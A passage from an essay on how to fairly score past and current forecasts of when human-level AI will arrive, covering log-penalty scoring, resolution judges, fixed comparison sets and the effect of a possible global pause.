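| Cotra (2022) | 35% | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| Forecasting sites (June 2026) | 74% | 0.3 | 1.35 |

If the event has not happened by 2036, the 2020 and 2021 forecasts will still have almost the same score, and the 2026 forecasts will score much worse. If it has happened, the order will reverse and the older forecasts' scores will differ more. Cotra's 2022 forecast would then have given the outcome up to 3.5 times as much probability as Karnofsky's.

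A yes-or-no check in 2060 would be nearly useless for judging Karnofsky, because that is his median date. He and the researchers of 2016 both put the chance of AI by then at 50%, so they would get a penalty of 0.69 whatever happens. If AI has arrived by 2060, the judge should score the year it arrived. If it hasn't, the check would mainly favour Davidson, who gave an 87% chance that it wouldn't arrive by then.

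### What to fix before then

These comparisons will be fair only if people settle several things before they know the outcome, starting with the event being forecast. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* mentions at least five definitions of human-level AGI in use, and recommends asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers into an index. An index suits a vague idea, but it can hide that the parts came decades apart, so a judge of the reports should score the events separately.

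Someone also has to decide when each event has happened. Muehlhauser describes a Metaculus question for which the judges were chosen in advance. The question was whether certain companies would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of cheap nuclear energy by the end of 2018. Huw Price and Carl Shulman, who had bet on it, were to agree on the answer. If they disagreed, three named physicists would vote. A question about 2060 would also need a rule for replacing judges.

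The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. Their median answer was 2050, the same year as Cotra's median in 2020 and about twenty years later than the sites' forecasts in AI Digest. An early date is therefore not yet the settled view, although people who call the 2020 forecasts refuted sometimes assume it is. The panel's later date may partly reflect the years it could take a majority of experts to agree.

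The list of rival forecasts should be fixed in advance too, or critics will be able to choose whichever old forecast turned out well. For Cotra's model, the list should specify which run counts. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her conservative, best-guess and aggressive probabilities for 2036 as 2%, 18% and 45%. If AI arrives by then, the aggressive run will have given it more than twenty times the probability that the conservative run did. The list should also include a baseline such as Davidson's.

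Some current forecasts need clarifying before anyone can score them. AI Digest lists an 80% chance of AGI before 2039 but a 78% chance before 2040, which is inconsistent if both refer to the same event. The figures presumably come from separate questions with different forecasters.

The logarithmic penalty is a reasonable choice of score, but the judge also needs a way to fill the gaps between published dates. A fixed rule, along with the model's full curve where one survives, is safer than asking Karnofsky and Cotra what they had in mind for those years, because events since 2021 would influence their answers. New forecasters can avoid the problem by publishing a probability for every year, with separate figures for dates after 2100 and for never.

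Forecasts should be compared only with others made with similar information. Cotra's 2022 forecast does better than her 2020 model on all four dates in the table, but she had two more years of results to learn from. Even a few weeks can matter. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the survey of its participants ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so some of them answered after using ChatGPT.

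Government intervention would make the forecasts harder to judge. A treaty that delayed AI by twenty years would make Cotra's forecast look too early, but her report did not model outside events that might halt AI research. AI Digest lists a 29% chance that a global pause on AI will be enacted within the next decade. If that happens, a judge could cancel the comparison, or score everyone as usual on the grounds that a forecast of a date should allow for politics. Either rule is defensible now, but anyone who chooses between them after a pause has begun will know which forecasters each rule favors.

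Paying forecasters for accuracy may not work for this event. A prize for predicting it will be worth little if AI makes everyone rich, and nobody will be alive to collect it if AI kills everyone. Forecasters who want the prize would do best to forecast as though neither will happen, which makes their dates too late. A public record of each person's forecasts, kept by someone who hasn't made one, avoids part of this problem and costs almost nothing.
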